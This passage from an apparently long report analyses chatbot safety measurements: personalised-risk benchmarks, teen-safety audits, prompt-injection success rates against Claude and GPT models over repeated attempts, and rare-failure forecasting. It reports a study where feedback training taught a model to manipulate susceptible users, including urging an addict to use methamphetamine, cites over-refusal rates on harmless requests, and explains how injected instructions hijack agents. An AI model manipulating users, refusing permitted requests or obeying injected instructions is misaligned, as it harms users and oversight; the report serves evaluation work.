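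Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each reply twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in view. Advice that scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable client. For clients of medium vulnerability, the rating fell by about a point for health advice and barely changed for financial advice. Advice to low-vulnerability clients scored 5 to 6, so the generic rating was about right for them or slightly too harsh.

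Low scores among a small group of highly vulnerable users would barely lower the average. If such users made up 5% of a chatbot's users and scored 3, while everyone else scored 5, the average would be 4.9.

People who ask for advice often describe their situation, which might make the model's answer safer. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme to rank 14 personal facts by how likely they would be to mention them. Ten professionals per theme ranked the same facts by their importance for safe advice. The researchers added the top one, three or five facts to each question and collected new replies. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. It made no significant difference whose ranking they used, which isn't surprising because the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5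 facts for health and 3.75 for money.

The study's main weakness is that no human experts checked o3's ratings. A model that has just read a list of someone's misfortunes may rate even a good reply as riskier. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured by finding the same pattern for all three models and both subjects, but o3 scored every reply, so a bias in its ratings would produce the same pattern. They advise caution about the size of the gap but are more confident in its direction. The study also covers only single questions, whereas a real user might reveal more over a long conversation, or the chatbot might remember details from an earlier one.

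### Giving the model a profile

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit from telling a model about its user. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios drawn from Reddit posts and synthetic examples. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Each question comes with a profile of ten user attributes, including age, finances, emotional state and any history of self-harm.

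Six models answered the questions with and without the profile. GPT-4o, which had the profile in both cases, rated the replies on a five-point scale for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's circumstances. The average rating rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it.

Wu and colleagues describe this as a 43.2% improvement in safety, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a scale of 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the scores would be 1.79 and 3.00, an improvement of 68%. Neither percentage measures a fall in the harm rate. Two of the three ratings also measure qualities other than danger, and a model can hardly tailor its reply to circumstances it doesn't know about.

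Differences in the profiles may also explain why PENGUIN shows a larger benefit than *Safe for Whom?*. PENGUIN gave models all ten attributes, including those people might be most reluctant to volunteer, whereas *Safe for Whom?* added at most five facts that users said they would be likely to mention.

A chatbot could ask for the missing facts. Wu and colleagues built a method called RAISE to choose which questions to ask. In advance, it searches possible sequences of questions and stores the one that improves safety scores most for each kind of request. During a conversation, it retrieves the sequence for the most similar request and asks the questions one at a time. After each answer, a second component decides whether the model has enough information to reply.

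| | Average safety score (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 2.86 |
| Asks questions until it knows enough to reply | 3.56 |
| Also chooses which questions to ask first | 3.77 |

Most of the gain came from having the model wait to answer until it had some information. With the full method, models asked an average of only 2.7 questions and achieved about three-quarters of the gain they got from a complete profile. But the benchmark's users are written profiles, which never lie or leave the conversation, and someone in crisis may do either when a chatbot asks about self-harm.

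A third benchmark, U-SafeBench, tests whether models refuse requests that are dangerous only for certain people. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,507 such requests with 157 profiles of people with medical conditions or criminal records. One request, about how long a person can go without eating, is ordinary from most people but worrying from somebody with anorexia. The 18 models tested refused 18.6% of the requests on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%.

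These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The trade-off between refusing risky requests and answering harmless ones is more lasting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 30.5% of requests when the profile described a healthy adult with no criminal record. When the researchers had it list what a given user should avoid before answering, it refused 83.5% of the risky requests and only 25.4% of the harmless ones. Averaged over 15 models, the same technique raised the refusal rate for risky requests only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

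U-SafeBench counts only refusals as safe. A reply could fail for answering the question even if it also warned the person with anorexia about the dangers of fasting and suggested seeing a doctor. The researchers also cut replies off at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, so a warning near the end of a long answer would have been lost.

### Training on user feedback

All three benchmarks treat vulnerability as something a model overlooks, but training can also teach a model to look for it. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to get good ratings from simulated users who wanted things like emotional support or help with a booking. The model learned to manipulate and deceive users when this pleased them. In one example, it encouraged a recovering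 addict to take methamphetamine to get through a working week.

The researchers then made only a small minority of the simulated users susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving well towards almost everybody else.

A made-up calculation shows why training can favour this. Suppose everyone rates a helpful reply 7 out of 10. The susceptible 2% rate a manipulative reply 10, and the other 98% rate it 1.

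| Behaviour | Average rating | Share of all users manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 7.00 | 0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 1.18 | 100% |
| Manipulates only the susceptible 2% | 7.06 | 2% |

Manipulating only the susceptible users gets the highest average rating, so training on ratings pushes the model to do this. A developer who tracked the average rating would see it rise slightly. The harm rate would be 2% across all users but 100% among susceptible users.

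Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly did not detect the change in the trained models. Adding safety examples to the training data, or using a second model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The experiment used simulated users and a model much weaker than today's, and it trained directly on their ratings, whereas commercial developers combine many signals. But OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Its tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of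 users who tried the update seemed to like it.

That update flattered people in general, so it isn't evidence that a commercial model has singled out a susceptible minority. But training on user ratings could produce such a model, since users in Sharma and colleagues' data tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably. A developer that trains on user ratings needs to check the model's behaviour separately for the users most likely to reward bad replies.

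### A trial with 981 people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI tested some of these differences. Over four weeks, 981 adults sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

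The effects of the assigned conditions depended on how much people used the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed to leave users less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank with heavy use, particularly for the neutral voice. Users who discussed personal topics tended to be slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended conversations. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence.

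People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the study. Those who tended to form strong attachments, or who trusted the chatbot more, also fared worse. An average over all 981 participants would therefore be a poor description of heavy users and people prone to attachment.

The trial randomly assigned voices and topics but not the amount of use or personality traits. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't measure the effect of using one at all.

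A trial of this size also could not show much about the rarest and most serious risks. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%, one or two of the 981 participants would show suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had about 109 people. If 2% of people were as susceptible as the simulated users in the feedback experiment, each combination would include about two of them, far too few to compare.

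### Simulated teenagers

Outside groups have tried to reach rarer users by pretending to be them. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, set up accounts for imaginary teenagers aged 13 to 17 and sent ChatGPT over 4,000 prompts from them. The launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 created a natural experiment, because the institute had run a full set of tests in July and early August and repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI applies to teenagers' accounts, not a separate model. The comparison could still mislead if OpenAI changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

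The results, published in October, were mixed. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), ChatGPT generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but it was worse at recognising when a teenager needed outside help. It missed more than one in four cases in which testers thought it should have referred the user to a crisis service. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five harms the institute considers most severe. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had similarly reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but often failed to recognise mental health conditions.

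OpenAI disputed that the new findings show how its safeguards work in practice. It objected to the timing of the parental-alert tests and told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in crisis hotline information displayed to users under 18 over the same period.

That increase doesn't answer the criticism, because it is an increase in the number of displays, while the institute measured a share of cases. Suppose the number of teenagers who need a referral rises from 10,000 to 20,000, while the share who get one falls from 80% to 70%. Referrals would rise from 8,000 to 14,000, but the number of teenagers missed would also rise, from 2,000 to 6,000. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing the share, though its graders and the institute's might disagree about who needed a referral.

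The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. Testers using accounts registered as adult told ChatGPT that they were 13, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after many days. OpenAI says that it waits for several signals instead of trusting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get some extra protection, but less than in the teenage version. The delay may be reasonable for identifying most teenagers, but it leaves a teenager who is new to ChatGPT and in an acute crisis with the weaker protection until the prediction is made.

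In November, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published much worse figures. It judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm and wrote a farewell letter for a supposed 13-year-old. In almost all cases, it also failed to notify parents.

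CCDH's figure doesn't measure how often children's ordinary conversations go wrong. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes the group's earlier test, in which each of three invented teenagers sent 20 prompts about a single danger, such as suicide or eating disorders. CCDH repeated all 60 prompts 20 times through the API, which bypasses protections that OpenAI builds into ChatGPT, such as parental controls, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. That figure would have a margin of error of about 3 points if the responses were independent, but about 13 points if each prompt always got the same verdict, because the test would then amount to only 60 results. The fall from 53% to 41% is therefore weak evidence of improvement, especially if the prompts or the grading also changed.

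The examples are stronger evidence than the percentages. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the 2025 conversations and found that ChatGPT usually gave a warning but then produced detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. A single such plan proves that the failure is possible for a teenager who writes in that way, but it doesn't show how many teenagers do.

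Neither group is disinterested. CCDH campaigns on online harms and says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes. The best check would be for the groups to publish their full transcripts and for OpenAI to run the same prompts on fully linked accounts.

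### Protection fitted to the person

If the same reply is safe for one user and dangerous for another, a developer has a good reason to treat them differently. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky had many questions about OpenAI's plans for teenagers but still thought a separate experience for minors was the right direction. However, the developer has to find out who the user is, and every way of doing so has drawbacks.

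OpenAI estimates a user's age from the account's age, when and how they use it, what they talk about and the age they state. This protects some teenagers who lie about their age, but it also requires analysing adults' behaviour. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million were adults and the system mistook 1% of them for teenagers, nine million adults would get a restricted version.

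A system can also carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The institute's testers think ChatGPT's parental alerts work this way, since only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered an alert. If so, a parent is less likely to get a false alarm over one dark joke, but a teenager who opens a new account and describes a suicide plan may trigger nothing. Common Sense Media found in an earlier assessment that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late.

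Other systems profile each user in more detail. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guardrail that extracts a profile from a user's chat history, scores the risk of each request from 0 to 100, and then allows it, allows it with safeguards, offers an alternative or refuses. A profile useful for this purpose would record conditions such as depression, addiction or pregnancy. Users may never have meant to disclose this information, and a leak or court order could expose it.

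Questions like those in RAISE respect privacy more than covert inference does, because users can see what the chatbot is asking about and can decline to answer. The questions will still miss people who hide their distress.

Even accurate information about a user can lead to paternalism. Under U-SafeBench, an AI shopping assistant should refuse to buy margarita ingredients for an adult with depression, and a chatbot should refuse to tell someone convicted of arson how to start a fire quickly, even though that person may be going camping. A shop assistant wouldn't ask customers about their mental health or criminal record. People who learn that mentioning depression leads to refusals will probably stop mentioning it, and the chatbot then won't have the information it needs to protect them.

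How much evidence a developer needs should depend on how the system will use it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both groups. It flags 45 vulnerable users and 95 others. If the system adds a crisis line to its reply, the 95 lose a few seconds. If it refuses flagged users' requests or contacts their families, about two-thirds of these interventions affect people who didn't need them. Weak evidence can justify asking a question or giving a gentler answer, but refusals and alerts need much stronger evidence.

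### One reply for everyone who might ask

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, handles uncertainty about the user differently. Many people with different needs and intentions send Claude similar messages, so its choice of reply works more like a policy than an individual decision. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message in a given context and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can answer others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

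This approach requires no stored profile and doesn't treat a user as a suspect because of a diagnosis. But the best policy overall can be bad for a minority. An example from In and colleagues is a user who asks how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. Suppose 1,000 people ask this, and a plain answer harms the 10 who are in crisis and helps each of the other 990 by the same amount. Answering plainly is still the better policy overall unless it harms each person in crisis more than 99 times as much as it helps each of the others.

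A developer can reduce the conflict by looking for a reply that suits both groups. Claude could explain how to take the drug safely, what to do after an overdose and where to get help, without naming a dangerous dose. Most of the 990 would lose little, but a nurse who needed to know that dose would lose more and could reasonably object.

The mix of people also changes with the context. If the same question follows an hour of messages about feeling hopeless, perhaps 300 of the 1,000 people who might have written that conversation are in crisis. A plain answer would be the worse policy if it harmed each person in crisis more than about 2.3 times as much as it helped each of the others. A single policy for all senders can therefore give different people different replies, as long as the replies differ because of the context.

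The disagreement about personalised protection is mostly about how much context to use. What a user has written in the current conversation is the easiest to justify using, because the model has to read it anyway. Last month's conversations and a predicted age would sometimes help identify a person in danger whose current message looks ordinary. But to use them, a company has to keep or infer sensitive information about all its users, most of whom will never be in such danger.

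## Attack tests with repeated attempts

The simulated users in those experiments mostly wanted help from the chatbot, whereas an attacker chooses the target and the wording to make the model fail.

A harm rate from ordinary traffic is a poor guide to an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an email assistant reads 10 million messages in a month, ten of them contain an attack, and five of the attacks work. The harm rate is one in 2 million messages, but each attack had a 50% chance of success. If 10,000 attacks arrive the next month and half of them work, the harm rate rises a thousandfold, even though the assistant is no more vulnerable. An attacker who fails can also try again, so his chance of eventually succeeding may be well above 50%.

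Developers therefore measure attacks separately. Many of their tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. If the attack works, the agent follows those instructions as if they came from its user. For example, an agent summarising someone's inbox might forward private messages to a stranger.

### One, ten and a hundred attempts

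In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm. Thousands of expert testers had attacked leading models in Gray Swan's online arena, and the firm kept attacks that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred.

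These figures probably cover more than hidden instructions. Anthropic published one chart for hidden instructions alone and another that added jailbreaks and users' direct attempts to override the model's rules. Anthropic later gave a regraded figure of 16.5% within a hundred attempts for hidden instructions alone.

The rise from 4.7% to 63.0% is steep, but much less steep than it would be if attempts were independent. The table compares the published figures with two simple models. In one, every attempt has an independent 4.7% chance of success. In the other, attacks succeed 7.5% of the time in 63% of the test scenarios and never in the rest. A scenario pairs one task with one harmful action that the attacker tries to cause.

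| Attempts | Published | Same risk in every scenario | Risk in 63% of scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The second model fits far better. When scenarios differ in difficulty, the weak ones fall early and further attempts mostly go to the harder ones, which flattens the average curve. Using similar attacks can also flatten it, because an attacker whose first idea fails will probably fail again with a slight variation on it.

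In the second model, however, the published 63% is wrong for every individual company, because each has either a weak scenario or a resistant one. A company with a weak scenario has a 54% chance of a successful attack within ten attempts and a chance above 99.9% within a hundred, while a company with a resistant scenario has no risk.

We also can't tell from the published figures whether the resistant scenarios carry no risk or a small one. Consider a second model, in which attacks succeed 8.3% of the time in 56% of scenarios and 0.18% of the time in the others. It predicts success rates of 4.7%, 33.2% and 63.2% within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, almost the same as the model with no risk in the resistant scenarios. But within 1,000 attempts, the second model predicts success in 93% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the no-risk model.

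More recent results show that the risk can be concentrated in one scenario. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario.

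The success rate in that scenario was therefore about 7.5%, 14 times the average. If each attempt had independently had the average chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. A company whose product resembled the weak scenario would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the 0.54% average.

### One model in different settings

The success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, Anthropic reported these results for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking:

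| Setting | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The two settings were tested with different attackers, although VentureBeat described the attack as the same. Both attackers were versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from models' responses. Anthropic had obtained a stronger version for the graphical tests because the old one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Against that older version, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0% in the graphical setting. The gap between 0% and 78.6% therefore reflects the strength of the attacker as well as the setting.

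The graphical results also rest on few scenarios. The percentages match 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them, and 14 is the number Anthropic gives for the later Opus 5 test. With so few scenarios, the true share that can be broken could be about 52% to 92% without safeguards and 33% to 79% with them.

The safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt by almost half, but they cut the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts by only about a quarter. The second reduction is smaller because the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, halving the success rate of each one roughly doubles the number an attacker needs, and 200 may still be more than enough.

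Stronger safeguards can also interrupt ordinary work with false alarms. In a test of 389 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.6 without extended thinking succeeded in one scenario with Anthropic's earlier safeguards and in three with its updated ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the updated safeguards raised only a fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic, so the change looks worthwhile for most users. Someone who handles very sensitive data might still prefer the earlier safeguards.

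### The newest results

Anthropic replaced Gray Swan's original benchmark because Claude models had almost stopped failing it. The newer benchmark covers only attacks that use hidden instructions. It grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Attackers try to make the model cause irreversible harm, such as by leaking private data or making unwanted payments.

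Developers have since reported results on at least three sets of attacks from this source. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios.

| Published by | Attacks | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 | Opus 5: 2.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 1,804 | Fable 5.1: 1.0%; Opus 5: 4.8% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 1,810 | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |

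GPT-5.6 Sol has two scores mainly because the attacks differ. Anthropic's July figure uses attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI also included attacks from April. The newer attacks seem harder to resist, since the score for Opus 5 also got worse when Anthropic enlarged its set of attacks. The safeguards around Sol may have differed too. According to its July card, Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra protection.

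No simple correction converts one set of scores into another. Sol's success rate rose by about a third between the two sets, while the rate for Opus 5 more than doubled. Part of the rise for Opus 5 could come from another change, because in the September test a safety filter sometimes passed its tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The September rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 is therefore a better comparison for Astra's 8.5% than the 2.0% is, because the two September sets are nearly the same size and draw on the same two quarters. On that basis, Astra's rate is a little under twice that of Opus 5, rather than the four times that the 2.0% would suggest, and more than eight times that of Fable 5.1. Even this comparison is rough, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, whereas the Claude models ran without their specific protections against prompt injection.

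Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average over different settings. Anthropic reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for graphical computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. For a company whose agent clicks through web forms, 4.1% is a better starting estimate than 1.0%. The system card for the newer Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

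### Attackers who adapt

All three sets contain fixed attacks, written before the test. A real attacker can study a model's behaviour and change their approach, so a model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one.

The results for Opus 5 in coding show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts and broke 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported that the same type of attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios, probably because Opus 4.8 now handled many of the tasks. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and broke all 40 scenarios.

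Anthropic also tested its probes, which inspect the material an agent retrieves and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. With the probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 18.21% per attempt, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The probes would help against someone with a single attempt, but they only delayed this attacker's first success.

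Anthropic calls this test highly permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up. Someone who makes 200 attempts on one company also risks detection. The 90.93% is therefore a stress-test result, not an estimate of the chance that an attack on an ordinary company will work.

These are good reasons to expect lower rates in practice, but they apply less to widely sold products. An attacker can buy the same product and practise on their own copy, where the victim can't see the failures. The permissive test's rates are therefore closer to those in practice for a standard product with default settings than for an agent a company has built privately.

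Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when a cybersecurity or biology filter blocks a request. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, always in a reply from Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, so the attacker succeeded in roughly nine out of ten of those.

In this test, a safeguard against one danger seems to have increased another by giving the work to a model that attackers can hijack more easily. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because the filter may have sent it the strongest attacks. On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally often against the two models when they answered in Fable 5.1's tests, at 0.06% and 0.07% of attempts.

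OpenAI trains its models against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests of hidden instructions. On those tests, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the success rate per attack fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of only about three between Sol and Astra. The two factors aren't strictly comparable, because one is per attack and the other covers up to 15 attempts, but a model may well improve most against the kind of attacker it trained with. Gray Swan's test is a better guide to how Astra would fare against an attacker it hasn't trained against.

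### No successes in 129 scenarios

Anthropic's best result for Opus 5 came from browser use. Its testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and in 15 without it. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, no attempt succeeded with or without extended thinking. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this result, but also noted that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

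By the rule of three, the 129 scenarios with no successful attack give an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten such attempts would succeed. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.23% per attempt, but only if attempts in the same scenario were independent, so the 2.3% bound is safer. Running the same scenarios with and without extended thinking doesn't double the effective sample size either, because a scenario that is easy to defend in one mode is probably easy in the other.

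Both bounds assume that future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones. According to Anthropic's September card, its browser attacks came from tests against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and its testers then reused them on newer models. If someone studies auto mode and designs an attack to defeat it, that attack comes from a different population. More trials of the old attacks would tighten the bound for those attacks but provide no information about the new attack.

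In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no safeguards resisted every attempt in the graphical test, even with 200 attempts per scenario. If there were 14 scenarios, as the percentages suggest, this result gave an upper bound of about 19% on the share of similar scenarios that the attacker could break. Three months later, Anthropic published results for the same model against the stronger attacker, which broke 78.6%, so the earlier bound held only for the attacker in the first test.

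Auto mode may hold up better because it has two layers. Probes check what comes in, and a separate filter blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic describes the layers as failing independently. If they did, and each missed one attack in ten, one in a hundred would pass both. But placing two checks at different points doesn't guarantee independence. An attacker who practises against both will look for attacks that both miss, and the combined failure rate for those attacks could be far above 1%.

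The zero result also applies only to people who use auto mode. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always uses probes but doesn't always use auto mode. The July card has no browser results for probes alone, so a company that turns auto mode off can't rely on that result.

### One attack on many deployments

A successful prompt injection can spread without extra work by the attacker. In Anthropic's example, one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. A public web page can do the same to every agent that visits it.

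Suppose an attacker tries an attack once against each of 1,000 agents, and each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 in the July benchmark. If the results are independent, the attacker can expect about two successes and has an 86% chance of at least one. Anthropic expects detection of repeated attempts to provide a defence, but it may never be triggered here because each target receives only one attempt.

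The results probably won't be independent, because the agents share a model and often the same standard product. At the other extreme from independence, the attack has a 0.2% chance of working on all 1,000 agents and otherwise works on none. The expected number of successes is still two, and each company faces the same risk as before. An insurer that covers all 1,000 companies would find this case much more dangerous, because it could face 1,000 claims at once.

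An attacker can also improve on the 0.2% by testing many attacks on his own copy and sending only one that works. For a company with a standard product, the risk then depends mainly on whether anyone finds a working attack before the developer blocks it, and much less on the average success rate of random attempts.

Using models from several developers should reduce the risk that they all fail at once, but perhaps not by much. Gray Swan built its benchmarks from attacks that transferred well between models, so the benchmarks show that such attacks exist but not how common they are. The attacks still worked better on some models than others. In the July results, the success rate within 15 attempts ranged from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

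Differences between products can also stop an attack from spreading. One company may require human approval for payments, while another may not give its agent access to email. Sharing a model also helps defenders, since a developer that learns of an attack can update its filters for many customers at once, but somebody has to notice the attack and report it first.

### The sceptics and the pace of improvement

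The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are quickly getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected in the comments that the paper behind the first claim concerns jailbreaks and doesn't prove that prompt injection is unavoidable. The reader accepted that current models may always have some trouble telling trusted from untrusted text, since they process both in a single stream, but thought that other designs might avoid this.

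The evidence for improvement is strong when the attacker stays the same. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's July tests. Both models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Graphical interface, per attempt | 7.14% | 0.54% |
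| Browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 3.70% |

Newer or more powerful models aren't always safer. In the browser test, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

A lower success rate per attempt makes attacks slower and easier to notice. If attempts were independent, an attacker in the coding test would need about ten attempts for an even chance of succeeding against Opus 4.8, and more than 120 against Opus 5. This would deter someone who has to attack the victim's own system, but it would do little to stop someone who can practise in private or who has an attacker as strong as the one Gray Swan built for the September tests.

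Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, discusses a public challenge run by Fernando Irarrázaval. Participants emailed an assistant based on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. The assistant had explicit instructions never to reveal it in response to an email, and all of the about 6,000 attempts failed. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, took this as a sign that the model developers' training is working, but he still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

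The rule of three would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.05%. But 2,000 people made an average of only three attempts each, so the challenge mostly tested brief attacks by many people. It provides much less evidence about a skilled attacker who works on one target for weeks. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded against the same model, Opus 4.6, in 78.6% of the graphical scenarios, which supports Willison's caution.

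His advice is useful because a company can follow it without knowing the true success rate. If an agent can only draft emails for a person to send, a successful injection may produce a strange draft that the person deletes. But one success in 10,000 attempts could be too many if the same agent can transfer money without approval.

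## Forecasts of failures too rare to observe

Attackers find rare weaknesses by trying repeatedly, but ordinary users can also run into them because together they send so many messages. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one message in a million. A test of 5,000 messages has a 0.5% chance of including such a reply, while a service that handles a billion messages a day would give about 1,000 dangerous replies daily. For this reason, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that failures that never appeared during development will become prominent in use.

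Models with similarly high test scores can differ greatly in how often they fail over many requests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares a model that is 99.9% reliable with one that is 99.999% reliable. Over a million requests, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about ten times. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the less reliable model would still have a 37% chance of a perfect score.

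### Measuring how close a prompt is to failing

A prompt can be dangerous even if the first reply to it is harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. If a developer samples 1,000 replies to a prompt and three are harmful, the prompt's elicitation probability for harmful replies is about 0.3%.

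They use these probabilities to describe the risk from a large number of prompts, n, in three ways:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply if the model answers each prompt once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

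Two services can have the same aggregate risk and very different worst-query risks. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of a harmful reply, the aggregate risk is 63% and the worst-query risk is 0.01%. If one prompt has a 63% chance and the rest have none, both risks are 63%, and only the person who sends that prompt faces them.

### Extending the line

A test of 1,000 prompts probably won't include a kind of prompt that turns up once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in the test to forecast how risky such a prompt would be. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

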